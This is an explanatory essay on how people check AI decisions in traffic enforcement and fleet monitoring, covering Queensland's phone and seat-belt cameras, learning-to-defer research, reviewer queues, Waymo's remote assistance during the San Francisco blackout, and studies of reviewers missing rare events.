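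IIS cited statistics from neighbouring New South Wales, where the reported error rate for similar cameras began at 4% and fell below 1%. In Queensland, error rates of 4% and 1% would have meant about 4,600 and 1,100 wrong fines in 2024. The New South Wales rate depends on drivers reporting the mistake or winning a challenge, so it leaves out anyone who paid a wrong fine to avoid the trouble. It may also include fines sent to owners of stolen cars, where the reviewers judged the picture correctly but the state accused the wrong person.

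Documented individual cases are hard to find. Seniors Discount Club's *‘Everyone deserves answers’*, a second-hand account on an Australian website, mentions a New South Wales driver who appealed and had an A$410 fine and ten demerit points dropped. CarExpert reports that Western Australia waived more than A$1 million in fines from AI-assisted cameras six months after introducing them. A government can waive fines for reasons other than a misread picture, so that sum does not measure the reviewers' mistakes.

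The Revenue Office's two reviewers appear to make a difference. They received 137,000 cases that someone at the supplier had already accepted, and about 23,000 (17%) did not lead to a fine. How many wrong fines still get through depends on whether the two reviewers judge independently.

Suppose all 23,000 drivers were innocent and each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of cases. If the two reviewers judge independently, they will both approve only 0.25% of cases, or about 58 wrong fines a year. If the second reviewer always accepts the first one's approval, the number rises to about 1,200. People who check a machine's work tend to accept its result, and a second reviewer may accept a colleague's decision in the same way.

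IIS visited the reviewers while they still worked for the transport department. They sat in open-plan offices, where passers-by could see their screens. They told IIS that talking over difficult pictures was vital to the work. When the department split the team between two floors, the reviewers began sharing pictures through software outside the secure system, and stopped once IIS raised the privacy risk. Discussing pictures helps reviewers apply the rules consistently, but if the second reviewer has already discussed a picture with the first, the second check is no longer independent.

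Two independent reviewers can also make the same mistake, because they look at the same picture. The rule against holding a phone may be simple, but it can be hard to see in a still picture whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone. This weakens one member's suggestion, at the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) on the audit, that the software's task is easier because transport law is "very black and white".

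### What the auditors found

The transport department audits the software each week to check whether its results agree with human assessments and meet the required standard. The supplier's contract sets targets for how accurately the software selects pictures for review, and the department meets the supplier every quarter to discuss them. The Revenue Office also reports problems, which the department passes on. The auditors obtained the department's accuracy calculation but did not publish the accuracy rate.

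They did find that the department had never carried out a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. Queensland has required one for every government AI system since September 2024. Its standard form, the Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment, covers fairness, accountability and the effects on vulnerable groups, among other things. The department had relied mainly on privacy assessments, which dealt with some of the same questions, including discrimination. The cameras were in use before the requirement began, but the department had had a year to complete the assessment.

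The Queensland Audit Office examined how the department managed ethical risks and did not judge whether the system itself was ethical. The missing assessment therefore means that the department could not show it had looked for every way the cameras might treat people unfairly, but it is not evidence that they did.

The department accepted the recommendations and promised to assess the cameras by the end of 2025. The transport minister said that the programme's governance arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risks", according to WhichCar, another motoring website. The auditors had used nearly the same words, but added that the department still needed to confirm that the arrangements worked. A month after the report, Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told the parliamentary committee that the department had not established adequate governance of the system.

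### The 205.7 million cleared assessments

People check every accusation, but that leaves 205.7 million assessments in which the software found no offence. The auditors describe the department's weekly audits but do not say whether they cover any of these assessments.

Checking a small sample of the cleared images would reveal little about how many offences the software misses. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of these images, chosen at random, and find no missed offence. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore rule out a miss rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence, but not one just below it. Across 205.7 million assessments, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 205,700 missed offences.

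That would be almost two missed offences for every one that leads to a fine, and a day spent carefully checking a sample of 3,000 might still find none of them. There is no evidence that the software is this poor.

In general, the highest miss rate consistent with a clean sample of *n* images is about 3/*n*, so larger samples quickly become more useful:

| Cleared images checked without finding a miss | Highest likely miss rate | Offences that the software could still have missed | Hours at ten seconds an image |
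|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 205,700 | 8 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20,570 | 83 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2,057 | 833 |

One reviewer could check the largest of these samples in little more than half a year. In practice the reviewers would probably find a few misses and could then estimate the miss rate directly. For example, three misses among 30,000 images would suggest about 20,000 missed offences, with a plausible range of roughly 4,000 to 60,000. The real number could be higher if the reviewers fail to recognise some offences in the sample.

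The main obstacle is privacy. The system soon deletes cleared pictures so that the state doesn't build up a photographic record of people who have done nothing wrong. IIS supported the deletion and recommended training the software further so that it would keep fewer irrelevant images. But once the system has deleted a picture, nobody can find out whether it showed an offence.

Victoria, which runs a similar programme, has rules that allow for both aims. According to *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026), operators must delete within 24 hours any pictures that the software rejects, but may keep those they need for monitoring for up to six months. In 2025, the responsible department kept some for too long while assessing the software's accuracy. Six months should be plenty for a sample that takes a few weeks to check, so the department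 could have assessed the software without breaking the rule.

### Does a missed offence matter as much as a false fine?

For the individual driver, a false fine is clearly worse than a missed offence. The driver loses money, gets demerit points, and has to spend time proving that the state is wrong. If the software misses an offence, the driver is in the same position as if the road had no camera.

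Missed offences can still lead to deaths. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads cites research that found using a phone at the wheel quadruples the risk of a crash and wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of death by 45%. Brad Battin, Victoria's shadow police minister, made a similar argument when an inspectorate doubted whether anyone had properly reviewed his state's rejected photographs. In remarks quoted by the Seniors Discount Club, he said the state would have a bigger problem if the cameras were letting distracted drivers off.

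However, reviewers see the picture after the driver has gone, so recognising the offence cannot prevent a crash on that trip. Fines work by deterring this driver and others from future offences, and the state can maintain that deterrence despite misses by running more cameras. If the software caught 80% of offences instead of 90%, about an eighth more cameras could make up the difference. But fining someone else correctly does not make up for a wrongful fine. It is therefore right to accept some misses to avoid false fines, provided that misses are not so common that drivers stop expecting a fine.

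### Drivers whom the software may miss more often

The argument is weaker if the software misses some groups of drivers more than others. Suppose two groups each commit 1,000 offences in front of the cameras. The software detects 90% of one group's offences and 60% of the other's, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The first group receives 900 fines and the second 600 for the same behaviour. Every fine is correct, so neither the reviewers nor the courts would notice anything wrong.

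IIS was satisfied that the software only sorts pictures by whether they show a phone or a seat belt, and that skin colour, body weight and type of vehicle are not relevant to it. The results could still be unequal, because a dark belt is harder to see against a dark shirt, a high lorry cab changes the camera's angle, and a large body may hide part of the belt. None of this is evidence that Queensland's software has such a fault. But the Information Commissioner, who had earlier listed false negatives and possible discrimination among the risks, continued to raise concerns about the use of AI after seeing IIS's work.

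The people who choose where the cameras go can also cause unequal treatment. Queensland places its portable cameras according to crash data, and IIS recommended that the department monitor whether its choice of sites is related to an area's income or ethnic make-up. In Victoria, police cited a history of relevant crashes for 90% of the sites they recommended, but the auditors examined 33 sites and found no crash records on file for 15 of them.

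Reviewers could look for unequal miss rates by taking a separate sample of cleared pictures from each group. Checking 3,000 pictures in each of ten categories, such as lorries or night-time driving, would take about 83 hours. The state could do this for vehicles and lighting without collecting sensitive data. Comparing drivers by skin colour would require someone to record it, which the privacy rules are meant to discourage.

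### How Victoria's programme compares

Victoria's cameras are mounted on trailers, which the contractor Jenoptik moves between sites. They take one picture from the front and one from above, according to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*. Several people at Jenoptik or its subcontractor independently check each picture that the software flags, and Victoria Police decides whether to issue a fine. Reviewers can reject a picture if they are unsure what it shows. Jenoptik and the police also meet to discuss doubtful pictures and improve the process.

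Between July 2023 and September 2025 the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles and the police issued 188,493 fines, or one for every 167 vehicles. Smy puts the cameras' operating time over that period at 160,754 hours in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit*, which works out to about 1.2 fines an hour for each lane.

Queensland's rate looks much lower. If the software made two assessments per vehicle, the state issued one fine for about every 900 vehicles. Queensland's drivers may behave better, or Victoria may choose sites where offences are more common. Queensland's software may also miss more offences, or the state's reviewers may require stronger evidence. Checking a sample of cleared pictures from each state would help separate these explanations.

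The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the checking of pictures works as intended and reduces the risk of wrong fines. Its auditors visited Jenoptik, watched staff verify pictures, interviewed people and read documents. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers Appendix C* (2026) lists the audit's methods, which do not include judging a sample of pictures again to see how often the staff were right. The audit is therefore good evidence that the process exists and that people follow it, but much weaker evidence of how many mistakes get through. The auditors also found that the department relies on Jenoptik's own data for some of the contractor's 21 performance targets and does not verify that data.

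The cameras' effect on safety is just as uncertain. The government reports that the share of road users breaking the phone and seat-belt laws fell from 0.69% in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.47% two years later. The department had expected offences to halve about every year, which would have cut the rate to about 0.17%. In surveys between 2022 and 2024, the share of drivers who admitted using a phone stayed at about 52%. If the official rate comes from the cameras' own detections, a change in the software or the camera sites could also have affected it. In that case, checking cleared pictures would be useful even if letting a few offenders go free is acceptable.

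The department did not collect data on crashes linked to phones and seat belts before the programme began, so it cannot yet show whether the cameras have prevented any. An independent evaluation has so far found that the programme catches offenders on a large scale, but does less to change an individual's behaviour than a fine from a police officer or an appearance in court. An officer at the roadside can also make the driver put the phone down, whereas a posted fine arrives long after the trip.

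## Sending only doubtful cases to a person, and what happens when they arrive together

Queensland uses fines to pay for checking every accusation, but a haulage firm has no such income, so it may prefer deferral, which sends only doubtful cases to a person. Motive's newer system works roughly like this. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives Facebook's content moderation as another example, and researchers have tried a similar division of work in breast screening. How much oversight a fleet loses this way depends on which cases count as doubtful and on whether its reviewers can keep up with them.

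### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the software's decision on a case is wrong, and *C* the cost of a wrong decision. If the software decides, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If a person decides, the firm pays *r* for the review and still risks a wrong decision, because the reviewer makes mistakes at some rate *h*. The firm should therefore send the case to a person when

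*p* × *C* > *r* + *h* × *C*

Dividing by *C* gives a threshold for *p*:

*p* > *r*/*C* + *h*

Suppose a review costs 1, a wrong decision costs 50 and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. The threshold is then 1/50 + 0.03, or 0.05. A case with a 10% chance of error has an expected cost of 5 if the software decides it and 2.5 if a person does, so it should go to the person. With a 4% chance of error, the software's expected cost is 2, so a review would waste money.

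The threshold changes a great deal with the circumstances (all figures are invented):

| Situation | *C* | *r* | *h* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 50 | 1 | 3% | 5% |
| An error means an unnecessary chat with the driver | 5 | 1 | 3% | 23% |
| An error could cost the driver's job | 1,000 | 1 | 3% | 3.1% |
| Each review takes ten times as long | 50 | 10 | 3% | 23% |
| The reviewer is often wrong too | 50 | 1 | 25% | 27% |

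The last row is realistic for some questions. The coders of the American crash recordings disagreed with senior staff on 20% to 30% of their main answers about driver behaviour. If the senior staff were right, the coders were wrong so often that a case in which the software has a 20% chance of error is still safer left to the software, even though it looks doubtful. The threshold never falls below *h*, however large *C* becomes, because below that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the software. A driver who faces dismissal may still want a person to decide, but accuracy is not a reason to send such a case to one.

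The rule also treats all errors alike, although a false accusation usually does more harm than a missed offence. Suppose a false accusation has a weight of 50 and a missed offence a weight of 5, with *r* and *h* as in the basic example. Comparing the three options (clear, accuse or review) then shows that the software should clear a clip if the chance that it shows an offence is below about 39%, accuse the driver if the chance is above about 98%, and send everything in between to a person. A fleet that instead reviewed the clips closest to 50% would spend its reviewers' time on the wrong cases, because it would let the software accuse drivers when the chance of an offence was only 90%.

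### More doubtful cases than reviewers

Now suppose that 1,200 cases a day pass the threshold of 5% and the staff can review 800. Assume that the software has an average error chance of 20% on the 800 most doubtful cases and 7% on the other 400. The firm has several choices:

| What the firm does | Expected wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|
| Hires enough staff to review all 1,200 | 36 |
| Reviews the 800 most doubtful and lets the software decide the rest | 52 |
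| Reviews all 1,200 in two thirds of the time, which doubles the reviewers' error rate to 6% | 72 |
| Reviews the first 800 to arrive and lets the software decide the rest | 87 |
| Lets the software decide all 1,200 | 188 |

Checking the most doubtful cases first is the best use of a fixed staff. Hurrying would be better only if reviewers made fewer than 52 mistakes in 1,200 rushed reviews, an error rate of about 4.3%.

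Reviewing only the 800 most doubtful cases has the same effect as raising the threshold. If the last case to get a review has a *p* of 9%, the firm is behaving as if a review cost 3 instead of 1, since 3/50 + 0.03 is 0.09. The higher figure includes the benefit lost by not spending the reviewer's time on another case. It is also a reason to hire more reviewers, because reviewing the other 400 cases would cost 400 a day and prevent 16 errors worth 800.

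The firm could also let the unreviewed cases pile up, but the backlog would grow by 400 a day. After five days it would hold 2,000 cases, or two and a half days of work, and it would not clear unless fewer cases arrived.

### Why the probabilities must be honest

This works only if *p* is close to the truth. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that it is wrong in about 2% of the cases to which it gives a 2% chance of error. Suppose that a model gives 10,000 cases a 2% chance of error but is wrong in 10% of them. Under the basic rule, all 10,000 stay with the software, which makes 1,000 mistakes, when 200 were expected and reviewers would have made 300.

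A fleet can test calibration by grouping cases by their estimated probability of error, having people check a sample from each group, and comparing the actual error rate with the estimate. If cases with an estimated 2% chance of error are wrong 10% of the time, engineers can relabel them as 10% without retraining the model. The sample has to include cases the software settled by itself, because the cases sent to a person show only how well the model judges doubtful cases.

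Even a calibrated model can be confidently wrong about a particular group. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 clips a 2% chance of error and is wrong about 20 of them, so it is calibrated overall. Fifty of the clips show drivers in dark gloves at night, and 15 of the 20 mistakes are among these. The real error rate is 30% for those clips and about 0.5% for the rest. All 50 should go to a person, but none do, because the model rates them as no more doubtful than the others. A calibration test that pools all 1,000 clips would not reveal this. Someone would have to suspect that gloves matter and test those clips separately.

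The probability must also refer to the right question. When the van driver brakes for the child, the software may be 99.9% sure that the van stopped hard, and be correct, but that figure doesn't measure whether the driver was at fault. A system that used it to decide which clips to send to a person would never send this one.

### Training the model around its reviewers

The simplest systems pass a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is low, regardless of who that person is. Researchers call this rejection learning, and it goes back to C. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Each handover carries the same fixed penalty, as if every case were equally hard for the reviewer.

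Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed replacing the fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected error on each case, and called the method learning to defer. In their example, a model that screens for skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse. The model should therefore keep those cases despite its low confidence and pass on the ones the doctor knows well. In the terms used above, *h* varies from case to case and the model learns where it is low. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to using a fixed penalty if the reviewer's error is the same on every case.

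The researchers tested the idea on two sets of American records. One concerned whether defendants would reoffend (7,718 cases for training and 3,309 for testing) and the other patients' health (46,769 and 20,044). A second model, given an extra piece of information, simulated the reviewers. In one test, the researchers reversed 30% of the simulated reviewer's decisions about younger defendants or male patients, which left it less accurate overall than the first model. The first model learned to defer less often on the group whose decisions had been reversed and more often on the other. At every rate of deferral it was more accurate than rejection learning, and the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

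This is encouraging for a fleet whose reviewers are good at some things and bad at others. But the simulated reviewer of the defendants knew who had later reoffended violently, which gives away the answer in those cases. No judge has that information, so real reviewers may not bring as large a benefit. Madras and colleagues also found that a simple version with two thresholds on the model's score could not adapt to the unreliable reviewer, because the score does not show which group a case belongs to. A dash-cam company that uses only a confidence score to decide which cases to send to a person has the same limitation.

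Mozannar and Sontag made the method easier to train. Their model has one output for each possible label and one more for "defer". Training rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards deferring on the examples that the expert got right. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this produces the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a fee per review. Later work such as *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same form as the rule above, a fixed fee plus a weight times the expert's error.

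An alternative is to train the model by itself, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two models' confidence on each case. Mozannar and Sontag used this as their baseline. Its weakness is that some of the first model's training goes towards cases that the expert would have handled anyway. In one test with only 2,000 training images, their own method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the baseline.

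Their most useful test for judging human workload used small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about fifty people. The researchers simulated an average person by drawing from those labels.

| Method | Images left to the software | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 52% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Baseline that compares confidences | 79% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
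| Simulated person alone | none | | 95.2% |

The method made fewer mistakes than the person alone, with about half the human work, but it sent the person more than twice as many images as the baseline did. For every 1,000 images, it needed 278 more reviews than the baseline and made 12 fewer mistakes, or about 23 extra reviews per mistake avoided. The extra reviews are worthwhile if a mistake matters 50 times as much as a review, but if it matters only 5 times as much, the less accurate baseline is the better choice. The test did not penalise reviews, so it gave the model no incentive to limit them.

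Deferral can also make a system less fair, even when the reviewer is fair. In a test on 24,783 tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often innocent tweets in African-American English were flagged as hateful or offensive than other innocent tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the software alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the baseline method divided the tweets between the software and the reviewer, the gap rose to 0.449. Their own method did not reduce the gap significantly. A fleet should therefore measure error rates by group for the whole system, not just for the software and the reviewers separately.

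All these tests assumed a reviewer with unlimited time. Alves and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which assigns fraud alerts to simulated analysts who can each review only a limited number. Their method, DeCCaF, assigns all the cases together, which can reduce errors. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more clip. On the first clip, Ana has a 2% chance of error and Ben 10%. On the second, Ana has 4% and Ben 40%. If the software gives Ana the first clip because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of errors is 0.42. Giving Ben the first clip and Ana the second reduces it to 0.14.

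*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers teams of reviewers, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary over time. Both matter to review centres because their staff change, and a model trained around last year's reviewers may send this year's reviewers the cases they judge least well.

### Why queues lengthen so quickly

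A daily limit of 800 reviews hides another problem, which is that cases do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes cases in order, the cases arrive at random moments, and the length of a review varies randomly too. Let *ρ* be the load, the share of time for which the reviewer is busy. An arriving case finds *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) cases ahead of it on average, and each takes one average review time to clear, so

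average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × average review time

| Load | Average wait, in review times | Wait if a review takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

When the reviewer's workload rises from 80% to 95% of capacity, the reviewer handles about a fifth more cases, but cases wait almost five times as long on average. At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing and the average wait never stabilises.

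Large teams avoid most of this delay. If 70 reviewers share one queue at 95% load, the average wait drops from 19 review times to about a sixth of one, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. A large team can therefore stay busy and still answer quickly on an ordinary day.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but doubtful cases often have a common cause. For example, a team that can review 100 clips an hour might normally get 80. If a snowstorm triples the hard-braking alerts to 240 an hour for four hours, the team ends up with a backlog of 560. After the storm, it has room for only 20 extra clips an hour, so it needs another 28 working hours to catch up. If it could review 120 an hour, it would need 12.

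### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced such a surge on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer before moving.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day.

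Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, or about two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had refused to give the figures at a hearing in January, citing trade secrets. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which appears to confuse stops with cars.

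SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services, and that one caller waited 53 minutes. The surge had overwhelmed the telephone line as well as the remote staff.

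The total amount of work was probably modest. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. If every one of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes each for 70 people. They could easily have done this over eleven hours, but when many requests arrive within the same few minutes, some cars have to wait. A stopped car also delays the cars behind it, including other Waymos. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free one robotaxi before another can move, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

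Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right, though the software's rule for requesting confirmation was part of the problem. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars. With a fleet that size, a request took a few seconds of someone's time. In a blackout with hundreds of cars, each request also delayed every car behind it in the queue, and the rule did not account for that delay.

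Waymo has made changes to address this. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals and reduces how often they send requests. An alert now sounds when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, which should let managers react sooner. Waymo also told the city's supervisors that it had created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

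Having the cars ask staff for help less often removes a human check just when conditions are unusual. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without it, but Waymo has not said how many of them involved a person, or how often that person changed the car's plan. The checks had little value if staff almost always confirmed the plan, but if they often changed it, the new settings carry a risk that cannot be measured by counting successful crossings.

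Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would have shortened the queue in December, but they would be idle on most days and of little use in an earthquake that took down the mobile network. The cars would therefore still need a way to stay safe without an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US Senate that its vehicles should stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway.

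### How many people stand behind the cars

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats the staffing figures. Two weeks after replying to Markey, at a hearing in San Francisco, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

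Waymo's letter to the senator explains that assistants wait in a shared pool, answer one car's request within seconds and return to the pool for the next. This means that one person does not watch 43 cars. Assistants do not steer; they give advice, which the car can reject. The car resolves most requests by itself before anyone replies. Assistants may answer only the kinds of request they are certified to answer, so the pool for any one question can be smaller than 70.

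The ratio is therefore of little use in judging how much the cars depend on people. That would require knowing the number of requests per mile and the share of answers that change what the car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo does say that requests per mile have fallen over time.

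In a case described in the same report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that *h* is above zero for trained assistants too, and that the software does not always catch their mistakes.

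### What a late answer costs a driver

A person assesses a human driver's clip after the driving is over, so the assessment can usually wait. A fleet can leave the snowstorm's 560 clips until staff have time, and hire for the average day instead of the worst one. The exceptions are alerts about a driver who may be drunk or falling asleep, which are useless an hour later.

Delay harms the driver in other ways. A false event can lower his weekly score and cost him a bonus before anyone looks at it. He forgets why he braked, and the camera may overwrite the footage. If a flagged event counts until someone clears it, the wait harms the driver, and the firm has little reason to shorten the queue. Counting events only after review shifts the burden to the firm and gives it a reason to hire more reviewers when the queue is long.

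Raising the threshold on busy days creates another unfairness. A clip with an 8% chance of error would go to a person on a quiet day but stay with the software during a snowstorm. Snow is a good reason for a hard stop, so the drivers who most need someone to consider the circumstances would be the least likely to get a review. The fleet could avoid this by leaving the storm's clips out of that week's scores until the reviewers catch up.

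## What experiments show about people who check a machine's work

Reviewing flagged clips, deferring doubtful ones and checking samples are worth doing only if the reviewer notices the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with medical images and luggage scans but sometimes with dash-cam footage. People tend to overlook things they seldom see, and they often give a machine's answer more weight than it deserves.

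### Why people overlook rare events

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, repeated the test with dash-cam footage and no help from software. Licensed drivers watched a third of a second of video and reported whether it showed a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a pedestrian in the road. The researchers varied how common the hazards were and what they told people after each clip:

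| What people learned after each clip | Missed when hazards were common | Missed when hazards were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they were right | 18.2% (hazard in 50% of clips) | 39.7% (4%) |
| Whether they were right, after a chance to correct a slip of the finger | 18.0% (50%) | 34.1% (4%) |
| Only that they had missed a hazard | 16.1% (50%) | 25.6% (4%) |
| Nothing | 23.6% (50%) | 26.6% (4%) |
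| Whether they were right, with fewer hazards | 36.6% (10%) | 56.9% (1%) |

Each row is based on 16 people, or 32 in the last row, and at 1% each person saw only five hazards. The exact figures are rough, but the direction is consistent.

People had not become worse at seeing hazards. Psychologists separate sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a hazard from a harmless scene, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. If *H* is the share of hazards reported, *F* is the share of harmless clips wrongly reported, and *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, then

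sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

When hazards became rare in the first experiment, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4% of harmless clips. People's ability to tell hazardous clips from harmless ones hardly changed (sensitivity was 2.31 and 2.53), but they needed stronger evidence before reporting a hazard (the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99).

Using a stricter criterion when hazards are rare is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The rare condition had 20 hazards among 500 clips, so an average participant missed about 8 hazards and raised about 7 false alarms. With the more lenient criterion from the other session, they would have missed only 4 hazards but raised about 41 false alarms. The stricter criterion therefore cut the total number of mistakes from 45 to 15. It is worse only for someone who cares much more about misses,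 such as a person checking for undetected crashes.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be too high.

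The problem also affects very dangerous events. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined the dash-cam results with other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. With feedback after every clip, people missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare.

People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. Players of a baggage-search game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees phones could therefore still miss one in an unusual position, such as strapped to a seat belt.

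A company's video reviewers should miss fewer events than these volunteers, because they get several seconds of video and can replay it. They also seldom learn at once whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a weaker effect without such feedback. But Song and Wolfe still detected a small effect in the dash-cam experiment without feedback, and radiologists, who may not learn of a missed cancer for years, show a large one. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

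### Which remedies worked

Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of the participants in their last experiment that people often miss rare events, but found no significant benefit from the warning.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that failed in earlier research. Showing searchers which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference, nor did splitting the picture into two halves shown one after the other. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not remove the effect. Filming them improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

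Mixing in cases with known answers worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after each answer, the students found more of the other Ts, with hardly any false alarms. Airports already do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

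The benefit depends on what the test cases look like. When students had to find both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the test cases. Test clips of phones held at the ear might therefore do little to help people spot phones held in the lap. An older method, which inserted bursts of cases where targets were common and gave feedback, also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

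A second reader is the obvious alternative to inserting test cases, though Becker and colleagues describe the evidence for second readers as mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. A fleet would probably choose test clips anyway, because a few dozen clips cost much less than having a second person review everything.

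Misleading feedback can also make people more willing to report targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers did this by telling people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses. An employer could do the same to its video reviewers, but it would be lying to them and could spoil its training data.

The case for breaks is plausible but less direct. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and, as the title *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* indicates, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. That would support limits like the Virginia Tech institute's four-hour shifts for new coders. However, Kosovicheva and colleagues offered a break after every 60 clips, and their participants still missed rare hazards. Their experiment cannot show how much the breaks helped, because it had no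 comparison group that worked without them.

### What filtering does to the reviewer

Filtering clips with software saves time, and it also makes offences more common among the clips people review. In the earlier phone example, 0.1% of all clips showed a phone, but 9% of the flagged clips did. If reviewers respond as the volunteers did, they will recognise a larger share of the phones in the flagged clips than they would in unfiltered footage.

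Passing cases through several filters before review can make reviewers too ready to see an offence. In an experiment, volunteers wrongly reported six times as many harmless clips when hazards were common as when they were rare. Reviewers at the Queensland Revenue Office fine the driver in 83% of the cases they receive, so they may come to expect an offence and accept a doubtful picture too easily. The office could check this by occasionally giving them test pictures of harmless objects.

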